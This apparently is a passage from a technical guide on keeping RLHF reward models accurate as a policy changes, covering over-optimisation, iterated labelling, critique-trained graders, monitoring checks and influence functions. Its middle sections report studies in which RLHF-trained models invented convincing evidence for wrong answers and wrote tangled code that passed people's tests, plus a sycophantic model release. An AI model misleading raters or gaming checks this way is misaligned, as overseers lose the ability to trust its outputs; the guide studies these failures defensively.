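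The simplest method for the last step is to average each annotator's labels and treat the averages as the data. If 100 annotators' averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12 / √100 = 1.2 points. The developer can repeat the calculation with each prompt's average and use the larger standard error as a rough guide. With only three or four annotators, it is more informative to show how the result changes when each is left out.

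The developer can use the recorded times to check whether many annotators' choices shift together, for example after new instructions or a run of distressing prompts. If they do, the labels are clustered by date as well, and the developer should compare the periods before pooling the labels.

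## Training on the labels and renewing them as the model changes

Even carefully collected labels cover only the outputs that the policy was producing when people rated them, and training then changes those outputs. A reward model that was accurate in the first week may be scoring a different kind of response by the sixth. A developer who watches only its scores will see them rise and may miss any loss of accuracy.

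### Why a good dataset goes stale

Every reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and training favours the overrated ones because it favours high scores. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the reward model will overrate the top-scoring response by about 1.8 points. If the errors have a common cause, such as the preference for invented sources described earlier, the policy drifts towards responses unlike any in the labelled data. The reward model is least reliable on such responses, and over-optimisation begins.

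More labels on the original outputs don't solve this, because the best-fitting reward model can depend on which responses people labelled, as Munos and colleagues proved. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the same point to training, where the policy's responses keep changing.

One method aims to update the reward model without new labels by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In one test, a larger reward model both supplied the labels and judged the summaries. A small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time with this method and 62.9 percent with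 standard training.

It is unclear how much the weights contributed to the improvement. They vary so much for long texts that the researchers flattened them almost completely, turning a ratio of a million into about 1.01. Training normally penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point, but the method also moves that starting point forward at each stage. In a separate run, this change alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Old pairs also provide little information about behaviour that appears in hardly any of them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled responses, and reports faster training and better results.

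Collecting new labels is the more direct remedy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole cycle four times, collecting labels on the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable, because over-optimised policies were hard to recover. The policy had only 410 million parameters and a larger reward model supplied the labels, so the number of rounds is a poor guide for current systems. Still, old labels and early copies of the policy are easy to keep.

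### When the policy learns to look right

Fresh labels help only if raters can still judge the new outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the outputs of small models before and after RLHF. For questions about long stories, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer and the model's argument for it. Ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

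The researchers trained the story model against two reward models, one based on general chat preferences and the other on judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest official tests, which imitated how people check code.

| | Stories, general reward model | Stories, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs people approved (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
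| People's error rate, before and after (%) | 40.8, 48.2 | 42.9, 58.5 | 31.3, 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs people approved, before and after (%) | 46.7, 70.2 | 41.0, 65.1 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. People put in no less effort, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that could pass all the tests people thought of. One such program passed only 27 percent of the official tests, while the untrained model's clearer attempt at the same problem passed 58 percent.

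In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiments. The code cut off each story so early that the model lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

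The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The code for the programming set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such cuts are common in training software. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read it.

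The critique convincingly shows that the story results don't support the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They do show that RLHF can have this effect when the reward model has no way to check facts, so developers should give it the same source material as the raters. The programming result is better evidence for the claim, although passing two easy tests is a weak basis for reward. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

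A second AI rater may not catch persuasive errors either. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one AI model also became better at persuading models from two other families. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that what made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

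### Updating a grader with written feedback

Ye and Benton studied work that experts can judge well, but not in the quantities that training needs. In one setting, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans, stood in for the human expert and gave each output a written critique and a score out of 100. The everyday grader was a copy of the weaker model. The basic procedure has four steps:

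1. Train the policy against the grader.
2. Have the expert score about 100 new outputs every 50 training steps, and stop when the scores fall clearly.
3. Collect the expert's written critiques of the current outputs.
4. Update the grader and resume training.

The researchers updated the grader in two ways. With prompting, Opus turned ten of the expert's assessments into a marking guide for the grader. The researchers generated 10 or 20 guides and kept the three that best matched the expert's assessments. With fine-tuning, they trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and updated it at fixed intervals rather than when scores fell.

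The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which counts as recovering 100 percent of the gap. A method that raised story scores by 13.7 points would recover 35 percent. The table also shows how many times fewer expert assessments each method used than direct training.

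| Grader | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Prompting | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, fewer assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Prompting did not help with plans, where a grader that was never updated did about as well. It helped with stories, but marking guides brought little further improvement after the first update. Fine-tuning worked well for both plans and stories.

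Most developers could not expect savings this large, because the savings are measured against having an expert grade every output in training, on the order of 100,000. Even the lightest fine-tuning started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. At half an hour each, the first 3,000 would take a human expert 1,500 hours.

The study also shows how a grader can become outdated as the policy changes. Ye and Benton retrained the story policy from the beginning with graders from different rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the original policy's, so a test on those outputs would not have revealed which graders would do better later in training. After several hundred training steps, the later graders agreed with the expert better. The second- and third-round graders recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader did not.

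Written critiques were much better than scores alone for training the grader. When the grader learned only from scores, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of each update, even when the grader was trained on as many assessments as the heaviest fine-tuning used. Critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them. A score of 62 doesn't show whether a story suffers from clichés or an incoherent plot, so a grader may learn to predict the score from a surface feature that the policy can exploit. A critique names the faults, which the grader can then check for in new kinds of stories. This explanation is plausible, but the scores-only grader also gave its verdict without first writing any reasoning, which could account for some of the difference.

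The same AI expert supplied the feedback and judged the results, so the study shows that graders can learn Opus's standards, but not that human readers would prefer the stories. Human experts would probably also disagree with one another more. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

### Checks to repeat during training

A developer can watch for these problems with a few checks, repeated at regular intervals and whenever the policy or the AI rater changes.

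The most important check is to have people without AI assistance judge a random sample of the policy's latest outputs, because outputs selected for labelling give a biased estimate of average quality unless it is corrected. If the reward rises while the share of good outputs falls, the policy is probably over-optimising. This check will miss rare faults and small declines. If each check covers 400 outputs and about 85 percent are good, the developer has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 8 percentage points. The check will also miss errors that people can't see, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers' own spot checks have the same weakness. Developers should therefore re-examine some of the outputs that people approved, either by having experts spend more time on them or by running tests on the code.

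The developer should also compare labels with trusted labels separately for each source (people, assisted people and AI) and each kind of input. This can reveal that AI labels on medical questions have become much less accurate even though overall accuracy has hardly changed. But with three sources and four kinds of input, there are 12 results, and if nothing has changed and the results are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will differ significantly at the 5 percent level. The developer should therefore confirm any decline with a second sample before acting on it. The breakdown can also miss a fault that affects every category slightly, such as flattery.

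The developer needs to retest the AI rater's confidence on current outputs, because the original threshold may no longer suit them. Suppose the AI was right on 92 percent of the items above the threshold at the start, but is now right on 84 percent. People never see those items, so the developer should recalibrate the confidence and send more items to people. If the AUROC has fallen to about 0.5, no new threshold will help. A rare error that the AI makes with full confidence can still go unnoticed in these overall measures.

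Updating the AI rater is another reason to test it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that further training made judges from two model families favour longer stories more strongly when asked which story was more creative. Their answers could be confident even when they did not reflect anything a reader would call creative.

To test human raters, the developer can mix outputs with trusted labels into their normal work, using outputs from both the original and current policies. If accuracy falls only on the current policy's outputs, those outputs have probably become harder to judge. If it falls on both, the raters or their instructions have probably changed. Practice can hide a decline by making raters more accurate, so some new raters should judge the same outputs. The test will overstate accuracy if raters recognise the test items and take more care over them, and it can't detect errors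 that also appear in the trusted labels.

The developer should decide before training what result will stop it. A rule might pause training when quality falls more than 5 points below its best earlier level. If the rule compared each result only with the previous one, a policy could lose 2 points at every check and be 10 points worse after five checks without triggering a pause. The developer also needs a recent version of the policy to return to.

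A stopping rule can't respond to a fault that no check measures. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Tracing a fault to particular labels

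When a check finds a fault, the developer needs to know whether particular labels caused it. An influence function estimates how a reward model's total penalty on a small validation set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −(validation gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (label gradient)

A gradient measures how fast a penalty changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and H describes how the gradient of the average training penalty changes with those parameters. A positive influence means that the label makes the model worse on the validation set. Roughly, this happens when fitting the label moves the parameters away from the values that would give the right answers on that set.

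Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) approximated H and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 labels then took about 11 hours.

The researchers first reversed some labels in HH-RLHF to favour long or flattering responses. The method detected the reversed labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. They then applied it to the original labels, using a validation set in which the better responses were concise. People reviewed the 100 labels that the method rated most harmful and judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. They judged 38 of the other flagged labels to be right and 15 to be ties, so a developer should send flagged labels back to raters instead of deleting them.

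The validation set has to target the fault. As few as 50 pairs could be enough, but pairs from a different dataset lowered the AUROC for length to 0.62. Influence functions can therefore help explain a fault the developer has already noticed, but are much less useful for finding an unknown one. They also can't show which missing labels would have prevented the fault. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) similarly starts from a trained model's unsatisfactory responses, looks for their cause and tries to correct it.

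### A timeline example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant's outputs are 70 percent answers to general questions, 20 percent code and 10 percent answers to questions about medicines. The developer trained its reward model on human labels for pairs where the AI rater was unsure and on AI labels for the rest. Every two weeks, people without AI assistance judge 200 random outputs of each kind. The developer will pause training if the score for any kind falls more than 5 points below its previous best and a second sample confirms the fall.

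| | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Good general answers (%) | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Good code (%) | 70 | 74 | 77 |
| Good answers about medicines (%) | 88 | 86 | 79 |
| All outputs, weighted by share (%) | 81.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 |

In week 2, the 2-point fall for medicines could easily be due to chance. By week 4, the fall is 9 points, and a second sample of 200 gives 78 percent. The developer pauses training, although the average reward and overall quality are both at their highest.

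The AI rater is still right on 91 percent of medicine answers from the start of training but on only 80 percent of those from week 4, so its accuracy fell because the answers changed. People were not labelling these answers because the rater's confidence stayed high. The developer reads the rejected ones and finds that many recommend a dose without asking what other medicines the user takes. A pharmacist then re-examines 100 answers that people had approved and finds the same fault in 12 of them. The true share of good answers is therefore probably closer to 70 percent than to 79.

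To find the cause, the developer writes 50 pairs in which the better answer asks about other medicines, and uses them as the validation set for an influence function. Of the 100 labels it ranks as most harmful, 70 are AI labels that favoured a shorter, more direct answer. The pharmacist corrects the wrong ones. The developer also has people label 500 new pairs about medicines using the pharmacist's checklist, then retrains the reward model on both the old and new labels. After the pharmacist has checked a sample of the week 2 version's answers, training resumes from that version.

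The new reward model's scores may be on a different scale, so the developer can't compare them with the earlier 1.7. If raters now use the checklist in the random checks, they will reject answers they would have approved before, so quality may seem to fall even as the policy improves. For a fair comparison, they should also use the checklist to judge a sample of answers from the start of training.
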